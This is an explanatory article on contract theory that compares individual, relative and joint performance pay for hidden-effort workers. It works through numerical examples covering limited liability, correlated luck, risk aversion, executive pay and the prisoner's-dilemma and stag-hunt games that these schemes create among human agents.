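# Relative versus Individual Performance Evaluation: Which Scheme a Principal Prefers When Effort Is Costly and Hidden

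## What is the principal choosing between?

Individual and relative performance evaluation are two common ways of paying people whose effort the employer cannot see. Under individual evaluation, a worker's pay depends only on his own results, as with a sales commission. Under relative evaluation, it also depends on his colleagues' results, and he earns more when they do worse, as with a prize for the best salesperson of the week. Under joint evaluation, which is also common, he earns more when they do better, as with a team bonus.

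The choice among them belongs to contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties with different interests. Adam Smith raised the underlying worry in the eighteenth century, when he argued that sharecropping gave tenants too little reason to improve the land. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) dates the formal results to the 1970s and the work of James Mirrlees and Holmström.

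Two salespeople cover separate territories for one manager. Each can spend the week calling on customers or coast. Calling helps, but a salesperson who calls all week may still sell nothing, and one who coasts may get an order from a customer who would have bought anyway. On Friday the manager sees who made a sale, but not who made calls. If she pays a flat salary, both have a reason to coast, but if she pays only for sales, she will sometimes reward luck and sometimes pay a hard worker nothing.

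The manager is the *principal*, who wants the work done and sets the pay. The salespeople are *agents*, who choose whether to make a costly effort. Their effort is *hidden*, so pay can depend only on results. Economists call this problem moral hazard, a term that also covers the motorist who drives less carefully once an insurer bears all his losses. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) traces the problem to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect measurement. A fixed salary would be enough if agents wanted what the principal wants, or if the principal could see effort and pay for it directly.

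### The model

The survey *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) uses a model small enough to solve by hand. Two agents each have their own project, which either succeeds (H, for a high result) or fails (L). Each agent either works, at a cost c, or shirks. His project succeeds with probability p1 if he works and with a lower probability p0 if he shirks.

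The running example uses p1 = 0.6, p0 = 0.3 and c = 1, with effort measured in the same units as money. Working doubles the chance of success, but a single result is poor evidence of effort, because someone who works still fails four times in ten and someone who shirks succeeds three times in ten.

The principal announces the pay before the agents choose. She will see two results, so she can make each agent's pay depend on both. Write it as w(own result, peer's result). A contract is then four numbers, w(H,H), w(H,L), w(L,H) and w(L,L), and since the agents are alike, both face the same four. The three schemes differ in what happens to an agent's pay when his own result stays the same and his peer's result changes:

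- **Individual evaluation:** nothing happens. w(H,H) = w(H,L) and w(L,H) = w(L,L).
- **Relative evaluation:** pay is higher when the peer fails. w(H,L) ≥ w(H,H) and w(L,L) ≥ w(L,H), with at least one of the two strict.
- **Joint evaluation:** pay is higher when the peer succeeds. w(H,H) ≥ w(H,L) and w(L,H) ≥ w(L,L), again with at least one strict.

Papers abbreviate these schemes as IPE (independent performance evaluation), RPE (relative), and either JPE (joint) or CPE (collective). A manager uses relative evaluation if she pays an employee 4 for a sale when a colleague fails to sell, and 2 when the colleague also sells. If she swaps the two amounts, she is using joint evaluation. A tournament, which awards fixed prizes by rank, is one form of relative evaluation.

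The definitions hold the agent's own result fixed. A salesperson on commission may earn more than his colleague, but he is not being evaluated relative to him, because his pay would be the same whatever the colleague sold. The three definitions also leave out some contracts, such as one that pays a successful agent more when his peer fails and an unsuccessful agent more when his peer succeeds.

The four numbers in a contract must satisfy two constraints. The *incentive constraint* requires that an agent gain at least as much by working as by shirking, assuming the other agent works. If it holds, "both work" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by departing from it alone. Other equilibria, including bad ones, may also exist. *Limited liability* requires that pay not fall below a floor. The floor here is zero, so the principal can withhold a bonus but cannot collect a fine.

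If the agents' alternative is worth zero, the principal needs no separate condition to ensure that they are willing to take the job. An agent who accepts the job and shirks collects at least zero, so a contract that makes him prefer working also gives him at least zero.

### Cost first, then value

*An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) showed how to find the best way of getting an agent to take a given action. The usual method of comparing contracts builds on that result. The principal first finds the lowest pay that makes both agents work, then decides whether their work is worth that much to her.

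The separation is convenient because the cheapest contract depends on the probabilities, the cost of effort and the floor on pay, not on what a sale is worth. Fleckinger and colleagues therefore assume through most of their survey that the principal wants both agents to work, and they compare schemes by what that costs her. She prefers the scheme that gets the same work for less.

An agent's *rent* is his expected pay minus his cost of effort. Since effort costs the agents c under every scheme, a cheaper scheme reduces their rents by the amount it saves the principal.

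### What individual evaluation costs

Suppose the principal pays a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. (Paying for failure would only help the shirker, who fails more often.) An agent who works expects 0.6b − 1. An agent who shirks expects 0.3b. The incentive constraint is therefore

0.6b − 1 ≥ 0.3b, or b ≥ 1/0.3 = 3.33.

In general the smallest sufficient bonus is c/(p1 − p0). The agent collects it six times in ten, so his expected pay is 0.6 × 3.33 = 2. His effort costs him 1, which leaves a rent of 1. The principal expects to pay the two agents 4 in total, half of which is rent.

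The principal must pay double what the work costs because an agent who shirks can still earn the bonus by luck. With a bonus of 3.33, a shirking agent expects 0.3 × 3.33 = 1, and the principal has to leave a working agent at least that well off after the cost of effort. The rent is exactly what the agent could have expected from shirking, p0 × c/(p1 − p0).

The size of the rent therefore depends on how often shirkers succeed. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, notes that individual evaluation achieves the ideal outcome only if a shirker never succeeds. Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues (2026), in *Anonymous Contracts*, assume this in their model, so the principal can pay each agent just enough to cover his cost and keep the entire surplus. With p0 = 0 in the running example, the bonus would fall to 1/0.6 = 1.67, expected pay to 1 and the rent to zero.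 With p0 = 0.5, the bonus would have to be 10 and expected pay would be 6, of which 5 would be rent.

The second step is to ask whether the principal gains from inducing work. Work raises the chance of success by 0.3, so she gains from a contract that costs her 2 only if a success is worth at least 2/0.3 = 6.67 more to her than a failure. If she could see effort, she would pay 1 for it, and a success worth 3.33 more would be enough. Between those two figures, the work is worth doing but does not get done. If a success is worth 5 more, for instance, the agent's effort produces 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 at a cost of 1, but the principal would have to pay 2 for it, so she lets him shirk. The size of the rent therefore affects whether the work gets done, as well as who gets the money. A scheme that cut expected pay from 2 to 1.4 would make this effort worth paying for.

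### When individual pay is already ideal

No scheme can get the work done for less than 1 per agent, because nobody would take the job at a loss. Individual evaluation costs 2 per agent, so relative or joint evaluation could save the principal at most 1 per agent in this example.

That difference exists only because of limited liability. The agent's effort depends on the gap between his pay for success and his pay for failure, which has to be 3.33, and not on the level of the two payments. Without limited liability, the principal could start from the contract that pays 3.33 or 0 and subtract the rent of 1 from both amounts. The agent would then receive 2.33 if he succeeded and pay a fine of 1 if he failed. His expected pay would be 0.6 × 2.33 − 0.4 × 1 = 1, which just covers his effort. If he shirked, he would expect 0.3 × 2.33 − 0.7 × 1 = 0, so he would still have no reason to shirk. The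 principal would no longer pay the rent, and her expected payment would be the same as if she could observe his effort.

Fleckinger and colleagues derive the same contract and conclude that, if such fines are available, neither relative nor joint evaluation can do strictly better, because the principal has no further costs to save.

Economists often describe this benchmark as one with unlimited fines, but Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, show that the fine need only reach p0 × c/(p1 − p0), which here is 1. Smaller fines help in proportion:

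| Largest possible fine | Pay for success | Pay for failure | Expected pay | Rent | Least a success must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 6.67 |
| 0.50 | 2.83 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| 1.00 | 2.33 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.33 |

The principal can achieve the same result by selling the agent his own project. Under what the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls a franchise contract, the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps whatever the project earns. Suppose a success earns 10 and a failure earns nothing. An agent who works expects proceeds of 6, so the principal can charge him 5 and leave him 1 to cover his effort. He works because shirking would reduce his expected proceeds to 3, which is less than the fee. This contract is simple, but it requires a much richer agent, because he loses the whole 5 if the project fails, compared with 1 under the earlier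 contract.

Both contracts also rely on the assumption that the agent does not mind risk. Most people do mind it, and fines then don't fully solve the problem, even if the agent has plenty of money. Laffont and Martimort consider a case in which giving the agent satisfaction u costs the principal u + ru²/2, where r measures his dislike of risk. With r = 0.3 in the running example, the principal would pay a flat 1.15 if she could see effort. Since she cannot, she has to pay 3.15 for success and charge 0.85 for failure, which comes to 1.55 on average. The extra 0.40 only compensates the agent for bearing risk that the principal could have borne at lower cost, so it gives him no rent.

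In this model, linking one agent's pay to another's result can help only when fines are limited or agents dislike risk. Fleckinger and colleagues mostly work with limited fines, because the algebra is easier, and report that most results carry over to agents who dislike risk. The two cases are similar because both frictions restrict how much pay can differ between good and bad results.

Neither friction is enough by itself to make it worthwhile to link an agent's pay to a colleague's result. The colleague's result must also be useful, which depends on how the agents' luck and work are connected. Kambhampati (2024) notes that, for salespeople, the standard model recommends individual evaluation when their luck is unconnected and typically relative evaluation when common shocks affect them both.

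### Two successes or one shared success

"Joint success" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. In the model above, it means that two separate projects both succeed. Each salesperson has his own territory, the manager sees two results, and (H,H) is one of four possible outcomes.

In the other meaning there is only one project, as when two salespeople pitch together to a single client, who signs or does not. Much recent work at the border of economics and computer science uses this set-up. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) surveys a version in which the chance of success depends on which agents work, the principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and each agent receives an agreed share of the reward if it did. *Settling the Complexity Landscape of Multi-Agent Contracts with Binary Actions* (2026) starts from the same model. A result about "joint success" in this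 set-up does not automatically hold for two territories. Brüstle and colleagues treat the two settings as largely incomparable, because a principal who sees a single outcome has far less room to adjust what she pays.

With a single result, the manager cannot use relative evaluation, because there is no better or worse performer to pick out. She also cannot use it if there are two projects but she sees only the total, such as one sale this week with no record of who made it. She then cannot tell (H,L) from (L,H), so w(H,L) must equal w(L,H). Substituting this equality into the definition of relative evaluation gives w(L,L) ≥ w(H,L) ≥ w(H,H), with at least one inequality strict. Pay would be highest when nobody sold anything and lowest when both agents did, so no agent would work under such a scheme.

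## When does a colleague's result reveal an agent's effort?

An agent's pay should depend on a colleague's result only if that result helps to show whether the agent worked. This is a case of the *informativeness principle*. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) proves the principle for a principal with one risk-averse agent. In the model, the principal already ties pay to the outcome of the work and then observes a further signal, such as a supervisor's report or a record of the weather. A contract that uses the signal can make both parties better off if and only if the signal is informative about the agent's effort.

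"Informative" has an exact meaning here. Write x for the outcome, y for the signal and a for the agent's effort. The signal is uninformative if the probability of seeing x and y together splits into two factors:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a).

Effort a appears only in h, and the signal y appears only in g. Someone who already knows x therefore learns nothing more about a from y, and statisticians call x a sufficient statistic for a. If the probability does not split in this way, y is informative.

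In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's care affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down, but the machine also has a part he does not maintain. If the principal can find out which part failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when it was the part he does not maintain. With the example's probabilities, she adds the average life of the parts he maintains to the actual running time and pays him as if the machine had run for the total.

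A signal can be informative about an agent's effort even if the agent has no influence over it. A farm worker cannot affect the rain, but a good harvest in a drought is better evidence of his care than the same harvest in a wet year. A colleague's sales can serve the same purpose as rainfall data when judging a salesperson. The colleague's sales depend on his own effort and luck, but if both territories share the same economy, those sales are also evidence of how hard it was to sell anything that week.

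Holmstrom showed that any informative signal, even a noisy one, has some value if it costs nothing to collect and write into the contract. His proof does not establish how much. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes this principle as the result economists believe is the most robust in the study of moral hazard, and notes that researchers have tested whether executive pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that contracts leave out.

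Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, extended the analysis to several agents and concluded that "competition per se is worthless." In his model, comparing agents is useful only for extracting information about what each of them did. Dilip Mookherjee reached related results in 1984. Fleckinger et al. point out that a colleague's result, unlike a rain gauge reading, is itself the product of hidden effort. What the principal can infer from it depends on whether the colleague works, and the incentive constraint assumes that he does.

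### Which outcome to pay for

To apply the principle, the principal needs to know how strongly each pair of results points to effort. Fleckinger and colleagues measure this by *incentive efficiency*. For a pair of results R, it is

I(R) = 1 − Prob(R | he shirks, peer works) / Prob(R | both work).

The incentive efficiency of R is the share of R's probability that would be lost if the agent shirked. It is 1 if a shirker could never produce R, 0 if R is equally likely either way, and negative if shirking makes R more likely. Under individual evaluation in the running example, incentive efficiency is 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for success and 1 − 0.7/0.4 = −0.75 for failure.

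Incentive efficiency also measures how much motivation the principal gets for her money. Let s(R) be her expected spending on R, which is the payment w(R) times the chance of having to make it when both agents work. The incentive constraint then becomes

sum of I(R) × s(R) over all four outcomes ≥ c.

One unit of expected spending on R therefore provides I(R) units of incentive. The principal wants to provide c units of incentive with the least expected spending, and limited liability rules out negative payments. She does best by paying only for the outcome with the highest I(R). Her expected payment per agent is then c divided by that highest value, which for individual evaluation is 1/0.5 = 2, as before.

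A risk-neutral agent, unlike a risk-averse one, doesn't object to a contract that pays him a large sum in one case and nothing in the other three, so the principal can concentrate the pay in that case. Quintero (2004), in *Moral Hazard in Teams With Limited Punishments and Multiple Outputs*, applies this reasoning to a model where output can take any value in a range. The best contract pays only for the highest possible output. Because that exact output has zero probability, the bonus would have to be infinite, although its expected cost is finite. Quintero regards this as impractical and shows that capping payments leads to a more familiar contract, with a fixed bonus for passing a threshold.

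Limited liability also qualifies the informativeness principle. Suppose a new report lets the principal distinguish two kinds of failure, both more likely when the agent shirks. The report is informative, but it saves her nothing because she already pays nothing for failure and cannot pay less. A signal is valuable to her only if it raises the highest available I(R).

The principal pays for the outcome that gives the best evidence of effort because that is the cheapest way to make shirking unattractive. Holmstrom cautions that she is not strictly trying to find out whether the agent worked, since she already knows that a rational agent will work once the contract makes it worthwhile.

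### Luck that agents share

The simplest way to correlate two agents' results is by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on what the agents do. Fleckinger and colleagues add this amount, γ, to the chance that both succeed and to the chance that both fail, and subtract it from the chance of each mixed result. Each agent's own chance of success stays at p1 or p0, so neither agent's effort affects the other's chance.

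Two salespeople in the same economy would have a positive γ. If good and bad weeks are equally likely, and a good week raises both sellers' chances of a sale by about 28 percentage points while a bad week lowers them by as much, then γ = 0.28² ≈ 0.08. For an umbrella seller and an ice cream seller, γ would be negative. If rain raises the umbrella seller's chance of a sale by 28 points and lowers the ice cream seller's by the same amount, and sunshine does the reverse, γ is about −0.08.

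With γ = 0.08, the four outcomes look like this to an agent whose peer works:

| Own result, peer's result | Chance if he works | Chance if he shirks | Incentive efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, failure | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| Success, success | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Failure, failure | 0.24 | 0.36 | −0.50 |
| Failure, success | 0.16 | 0.34 | −1.13 |

The principal should pay an agent only when the agent makes a sale and the colleague does not, because that sale is stronger evidence of effort. If a hard-working colleague fails, the week was probably bad, and an agent who shirked would have had little chance of a sale. If the colleague succeeds, the week was probably good, and even an agent who shirked might have made a sale.

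The bonus for succeeding alone comes from the incentive constraint. An agent who works collects it with probability p1(1 − p1) − γ, and one who shirks collects it with probability p0(1 − p1) − γ. The difference is (1 − p1)(p1 − p0), so the smallest sufficient bonus is

w(H,L) = c/((1 − p1)(p1 − p0)) = 1/(0.4 × 0.3) = 8.33.

If the principal pays only for joint success, the two probabilities are p1² + γ and p0p1 + γ. The same steps give

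w(H,H) = c/(p1(p1 − p0)) = 1/(0.6 × 0.3) = 5.56.

In both cases γ cancels out, so the correlation affects how often the principal pays each bonus but not its size. At γ = 0.08 she pays the bonus for succeeding alone with probability 0.16, which costs 0.16 × 8.33 = 1.33, and the bonus for joint success with probability 0.44, which costs 0.44 × 5.56 = 2.44. Individual evaluation costs 2 whatever γ is, because it depends only on the agent's own probability of success.

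| γ | Relative: pay only for succeeding alone | Individual | Joint: pay only for joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.08 | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.44 |

Fleckinger and colleagues prove in general that relative evaluation is best when γ is positive, joint evaluation is best when γ is negative, and neither improves on individual evaluation when γ is zero. When γ is negative, rain that brings the umbrella seller an order should lose the ice-cream seller hers. If both make a sale, the weather can have helped only one of them, so joint success is better evidence of work than a sale by only one.

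At γ = 0 the peer's result is uninformative, and both successful outcomes have an incentive efficiency of 0.5. The principal could still pay 8.33 for succeeding alone or 5.56 for joint success, and each would cost her exactly 2. Under risk neutrality, then, an uninformative signal in the contract does no harm. Risk-averse agents would want compensation for the extra gamble, so for them the principal should leave it out. (This assumes that she knows the probabilities; uncertainty about what the agents can do is a separate reason for joint evaluation.)

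At γ = 0.08, relative evaluation reduces an agent's rent from 1 to 0.33. Effort is then worth paying for if a success is worth at least 4.44 more to the principal than a failure, down from 6.67. If γ rose to 0.12, a shirker would never succeed when the colleague failed, so the principal could get the work done for 1, the cost of the effort.

The principal doesn't need a precise estimate of γ to benefit, because the two bonuses don't depend on it and the ranking of the schemes depends only on its sign. Regulators use the same idea when they compare local monopolies that face similar conditions. The British water regulator, OFWAT, uses statistical models to set each utility's price cap based on the performance of the others. A contest for a fixed prize also removes common luck, though it uses less of the available information.

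### When agents dislike risk

Risk-averse agents need smoother pay, so the principal no longer puts everything into one outcome. She pays more in outcomes with higher incentive efficiency, and Fleckinger and colleagues report the resulting order:

- If γ > 0: w(H,L) > w(H,H) > w(L,L) > w(L,H).
- If γ < 0: w(H,H) > w(H,L) > w(L,H) > w(L,L).

In both cases a successful agent earns more than an unsuccessful one. With positive γ, a colleague's success reduces an agent's pay whether or not the agent succeeds. Failure counts against an agent more if his colleague made a sale in the same week, because a weak economy is then a less likely explanation for the failure.

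The earlier example of a risk-averse agent shows the size of the effect. The best contract there gives him satisfaction of 1 plus a constant times I(R), which produces the following payments:

| | Succeeds alone | Both succeed | Both fail | Only the peer succeeds | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 3.15 | 3.15 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 1.55 |
| Best contract, γ = 0.08 | 3.90 | 2.54 | −0.17 | −1.24 | 1.50 |
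| Best contract, γ = −0.08 | 2.36 | 3.36 | −1.53 | −0.26 | 1.49 |

Correlation lowers the extra cost of hidden effort here too, but by much less than under limited liability. A correlation of 0.08 reduces the extra cost only from 0.40 to 0.35, whereas the same correlation removed two-thirds of it under limited liability.

### When good times change how much effort matters

The rule that a principal should use relative evaluation whenever her agents' results are positively correlated depends on γ staying the same when an agent shirks.

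In each of two markets, good and bad times are equally likely, and someone who works succeeds with probability 0.9 in good times and 0.3 in bad times. The markets differ only in shirkers' chances of success. In the first, good times raise everyone's chance of success by the same amount, and a shirker succeeds with probability 0.6 in good times and never in bad times. In the second, good times help only those who work, and a shirker always succeeds with probability 0.3. Averaged over good and bad times, the probability of success in both markets is 0.6 for workers and 0.3 for shirkers, as in the running example.

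| | Good times help everyone | Good times help only workers |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's chance of success (good, bad) | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.3 |
| Shirker's chance of success (good, bad) | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Chance of joint success if he works | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chance of joint success if he shirks | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Chance of succeeding alone if he works | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Chance of succeeding alone if he shirks | 0.03 | 0.12 |
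| Expected pay, relative | 1.25 | 5.00 |
| Expected pay, individual | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Expected pay, joint | 2.50 | 1.67 |

The ranking reverses in the market where good times help only agents who work. Joint success has an incentive efficiency of 1 − 0.18/0.45 = 0.6, so joint evaluation costs 1/0.6 = 1.67. Succeeding alone has an incentive efficiency of 1 − 0.12/0.15 = 0.2, so relative evaluation costs 1/0.2 = 5, two and a half times as much as individual evaluation.

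In both markets, a working colleague's success raises the chance that times are good from 0.5 to 0.75, and his failure lowers it to 0.125. What this implies about the agent's effort depends on whom good times help. If they help everyone, they offer an alternative explanation for the agent's success. If they help only those who work, success is evidence of effort in good times but pure luck in bad times. An agent who succeeds while his colleague fails has then probably done so in bad times, so his success is poor evidence that he worked.

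The principal cannot tell these markets apart by studying pairs of agents who both work. In either market, such pairs succeed together 45% of the time and fail together 25% of the time, and each agent succeeds alone 15% of the time. She also needs to know how an agent would do if he shirked. If she assumes a constant γ and offers 8.33 for succeeding alone, working raises an agent's expected pay in the second market by only (0.15 − 0.12) × 8.33 = 0.25. This is less than his effort cost of 1, so he shirks. Individual evaluation would have induced work in either market, at an expected cost of 2.

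Fleckinger (2012), in *Correlation and relative performance evaluation*, concludes that the common view that more correlation calls for more competition is not robust. He finds that under limited liability, a higher correlation in equilibrium, when both agents work, tends to favour joint evaluation. The arithmetic for two agents shows why. Let γ1 be the correlation when both work and γ0 the correlation when one of them shirks. Comparing the two incentive efficiencies, joint evaluation is cheaper than relative evaluation exactly when

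γ1/p1 > γ0/p0.

In the running example, this means γ1 must be more than twice γ0. If the correlation does not depend on effort, γ1 and γ0 are equal, and the condition holds only when they are negative, which is the earlier result. In the market where good times help only workers, γ1 is 0.09 and γ0 is zero, so the condition holds. Raising γ1 while holding γ0 fixed makes joint success more likely for agents who work but not for a shirker, which strengthens the case for joint evaluation.

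Fleckinger and Kirkegaard (2017), in *Endogenous Correlation and Moral Hazard*, study an agent who controls both his performance and its correlation with an outside signal, such as the business cycle. A principal who takes the correlation as given is better off when it is higher, but she may prefer to encourage a lower one when the agent can change it.

### How large the difference has to be

Joint evaluation can be the better scheme even when effort also has some value in bad times. In *A simple explanation of the relative performance evaluation puzzle*, Celentani and Loveira (2006) find the exact threshold in a model with risk-averse managers, two possible results, and good or bad times that nobody observes. A manager who succeeds is paid more when a colleague also succeeds if working multiplies the manager's chance of success by a larger factor in good times than in bad times.

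The choice of scheme depends on the factor by which work multiplies the chance of success, not on how many percentage points it adds. Suppose that work raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 in good times and from 0.1 to 0.4 in bad times. It adds 30 points in both, but it multiplies the chance by 1.6 in good times and by 4 in bad times. Success is therefore better evidence of work in bad times, and the principal prefers relative evaluation. The same holds if work adds somewhat more in good times. If it adds 40 points, for example, it multiplies the chance by 1.8, which is still far below 4.

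The effect on an unsuccessful manager's pay can go the other way. Celentani and Loveira distinguish three cases:

| When work makes the larger difference | Effect of a colleague's success on pay for success | Effect on pay for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently larger in good times | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Similar in good and bad times | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| Sufficiently larger in bad times | Lowers it | Raises it |

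Only the middle case uses relative evaluation throughout. The other two mix relative and joint evaluation. Fleckinger also finds this mixture to be the general pattern when effort affects the correlation. Under limited liability with risk-neutral agents, the mixture does not show up in pay, because an unsuccessful agent gets nothing whatever the colleague's result.

In their numerical example, good times have a probability of 0.6. Work raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4 in good times, but only from 0.15 to 0.2 in bad times. The cheapest contract pays a successful manager 2.03 if his colleague also succeeds and 1.95 if the colleague fails. It pays an unsuccessful manager 1.00 if the colleague also fails and 0.91 if the colleague succeeds. The colleague's result changes a manager's pay only slightly because one colleague's result is weak evidence about the times. If the owner can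 observe the times directly, she pays 1.90 for success in good times and 1.59 in bad times, and her expected payment falls from 1.294 to 1.280.

Celentani and Loveira also describe how effort could matter more in good times. A manager who works can foresee whether his preferred project will fail and switch to a fallback, while one who shirks goes ahead with the preferred project regardless. Effort changes the outcome only when the preferred project would have failed and the fallback succeeds. If the fallback does much better in good times, success can be stronger evidence of effort in good times than in bad.

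*Common shocks and relative compensation* (Magill and Quinzii, 2006) covers a more general case, with any number of firms, many possible results and a continuous choice of effort. It assumes that better results at other firms indicate a more favourable common shock. A manager's pay for a given result should then fall as other firms do better if a more favourable shock always lowers the likelihood of that result under high effort relative to low effort, and rise if the shock always raises this ratio. These conditions are both necessary and sufficient for the rule to hold under every possible distribution of the shock.

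Magill and Quinzii show that much of the earlier case for relative evaluation came from models in which the shock adds to output. With standard assumptions about the remaining luck, such a shock always lowers the likelihood ratio, so a manager's pay for any given output falls as other firms' results improve. This can change when the shock multiplies the effect of effort. In one of their two-result examples, the reward for success grows with the number of other firms that succeed, while the pay for failure shrinks. The gap between pay for success and pay for failure is widest when most firms do well, because a manager's effort then has the most effect. In another example, where good times make effort less productive, the gap is widest when few firms do well.

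### Should executives gain from a rising market?

These results bear on a long dispute about executive pay. The standard argument is that if a rising market lifts every company, a chief executive should earn less for a given result when other companies do well. Companies have often not done this. Magill and Quinzii cite a 1999 survey by Kevin Murphy in which only 20% of large US companies explicitly used relative criteria for their chief executives' pay. Stock options, which had become the largest part of that pay, usually rose in value with the market.

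Many economists took this as a sign of badly designed contracts. One study of the oil industry found that chief executives earned more when the oil price rose, and attributed this to executives' control over their own pay. Celentani and Loveira offer another explanation. Suppose an executive's effort makes discovering new oil fields more likely at any oil price, but a discovery is more likely to produce high returns when oil is expensive. If that difference is large enough, a contract that always pays less when the price is higher wastes shareholders' money. They could keep the same incentives and spend less overall by paying more for success at high prices and less for success at low prices.

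The model also fits a more specific finding, reported in several studies, that companies protect executives from bad luck but let them profit from good luck. The top row of the table above predicts this, since a manager who fails gets more if others fail too, and one who succeeds gets more if others succeed.

That fit does not show that the contracts were efficient, because executives who set their own pay would also want protection from bad luck and a share of good luck. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether executives' effort makes a larger proportional difference in good times, which neither paper measures. Magill and Quinzii find this plausible for executives who mainly launch products, because an expanding economy can absorb more new products. But for executives who mainly steer the company through difficult times, their analysis implies that pay should be highest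 for doing well in a depressed market, and that ordinary stock options are the wrong instrument.

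## What do the agents choose and earn under each scheme?

The incentive constraint compares working with shirking for an agent whose colleague works. But the colleague can also shirk, and under relative or joint evaluation his choice changes the agent's expected pay. A pay scheme therefore creates a game between the agents. Predicting how they will play it requires an agent's payoff, which is his expected pay minus his cost of effort, for every combination of working and shirking.

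Under individual evaluation, an agent has no need to guess his colleague's choice. At the bonus of 3.33, his payoff is 1 whether he works or shirks and whatever his colleague does. He is indifferent because the principal has set the bonus at the smallest amount that will induce him to work. Economists usually assume that an indifferent agent works, and a principal who doubts this can raise the bonus very slightly.

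### Relative evaluation: a prisoner's dilemma

At γ = 0.08, the principal pays 8.33 to an agent who succeeds while his colleague fails. If the agent works and the colleague shirks, this happens with probability 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.08 = 0.34, so the agent's payoff is 0.34 × 8.33 − 1 = 1.83. The other payoffs are calculated the same way. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, then the colleague's.

| | Colleague works | Colleague shirks |
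|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 0.33, 0.33 | 1.83, 0.33 |
| **Agent shirks** | 0.33, 1.83 | 1.08, 1.08 |

If the colleague shirks, the agent earns 1.83 by working and 1.08 by shirking. If the colleague works, the agent earns 0.33 either way. Both agents therefore have good reason to work, since working never earns less than shirking and sometimes earns more. Yet each would earn more than three times as much if both shirked than if both worked. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise. It is a weak one because working and shirking earn the same when the colleague works.

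The tie creates another equilibrium, in which one agent works and the other shirks. The worker would lose 0.75 by stopping, and the shirker would gain nothing by starting. Neither agent is worse off than if both worked, and one is much better off. The principal is worse off because her expected payments rise from 2.67 to 3.17 and only one agent works.

The principal can remove this equilibrium at almost no cost. Any increase in the bonus is enough, as Ishiguro (2002) pointed out in a comment on *Optimal Incentives for Teams* (Che and Yoo, 2001). With a bonus of 8.34, an agent whose colleague works expects 0.3344 from working and 0.3336 from shirking. Working is now strictly better whatever the colleague does, and the principal's expected payment per agent rises by about a thousandth.

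Such a small increase is enough because an agent gains more from working when his colleague shirks. Working raises the agent's chance of the bonus by 0.3 times the colleague's chance of failure. If the colleague works, that is worth 0.3 × 0.4 × 8.33 = 1, which just covers the effort. If the colleague shirks, it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 × 8.33 = 1.75, which more than covers it.

### Joint evaluation: a stag hunt

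At γ = −0.08, the principal pays each agent 5.56 if both succeed.

| | Colleague works | Colleague shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 0.56, 0.56 | −0.44, 0.56 |
| **Agent shirks** | 0.56, −0.44 | 0.06, 0.06 |

Both agents working is again an equilibrium, but so is both shirking. If one agent shirks, the other earns 0.06 by shirking too and loses 0.44 by working. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Unlike the prisoners in a prisoner's dilemma, the agents agree with the principal that the best outcome is for both to work, but neither wants to be the only one working.

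Fleckinger and colleagues caution that the equilibrium both agents prefer is fragile, because an agent is willing to work only if he is certain that his colleague will. With a larger bonus, he will work despite some doubt, though both shirking remains an equilibrium. Working is worthwhile if the bonus times 0.3 times the colleague's chance of success is at least 1, so with a bonus of 6 the agent needs to be about 85% sure that his colleague will work.

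Agents who have worked together for a long time may have that confidence. W. Bentley MacLeod argued in 1987 that collective pay is less effective where people often change employers, because it requires workers to learn how their colleagues behave.

### Making work the only equilibrium

The cost comparisons so far have used *partial implementation*, which requires that both agents working be an equilibrium but allows other equilibria. *Full implementation* requires it to be the only one. Partial implementation is enough if the principal trusts her agents to coordinate on working. Otherwise, she must make working worthwhile even for an agent who expects his colleague to shirk.

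In the running example, the stricter standard barely raises the principal's cost under relative evaluation but doubles it under joint evaluation. If she pays only for joint success, working while the other agent shirks is worthwhile only if the bonus exceeds 1/(0.3 × 0.3) = 11.11. Her expected payment per agent is then 0.28 × 11.11 = 3.11, up from 1.56 and well above the 2 she pays under individual evaluation.

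She can do better by also paying something for succeeding alone. Write a for the payment after joint success and b for the payment after succeeding alone. Working must be worthwhile in both cases:

- if the colleague works: 0.3 × (0.6a + 0.4b) ≥ 1;
- if the colleague shirks: 0.3 × (0.3a + 0.7b) ≥ 1.

Her expected payment is 0.28a + 0.32b, and the lowest value that satisfies both conditions is 2, at a = b = 3.33. That is individual evaluation. As long as she offers both agents the same contract, the principal therefore loses the whole saving from negative correlation once she insists on a single equilibrium. (Unequal bonuses can recover part of it.)

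The choice of standard also affects the value of knowing which agent succeeded. Fleckinger and colleagues show that when joint evaluation is the cheapest scheme, a principal who sees only the total number of successes loses nothing, because she would pay nothing for a mixed result. They report an objection by Marina Halac, Ilan Kremer and Eyal Winter, who attribute this finding to partial implementation. The running example supports the objection, because a principal who sees only totals can't reward an agent for succeeding alone without also rewarding the one who failed. Ensuring a single equilibrium therefore costs her 3.11 per agent instead of 2.

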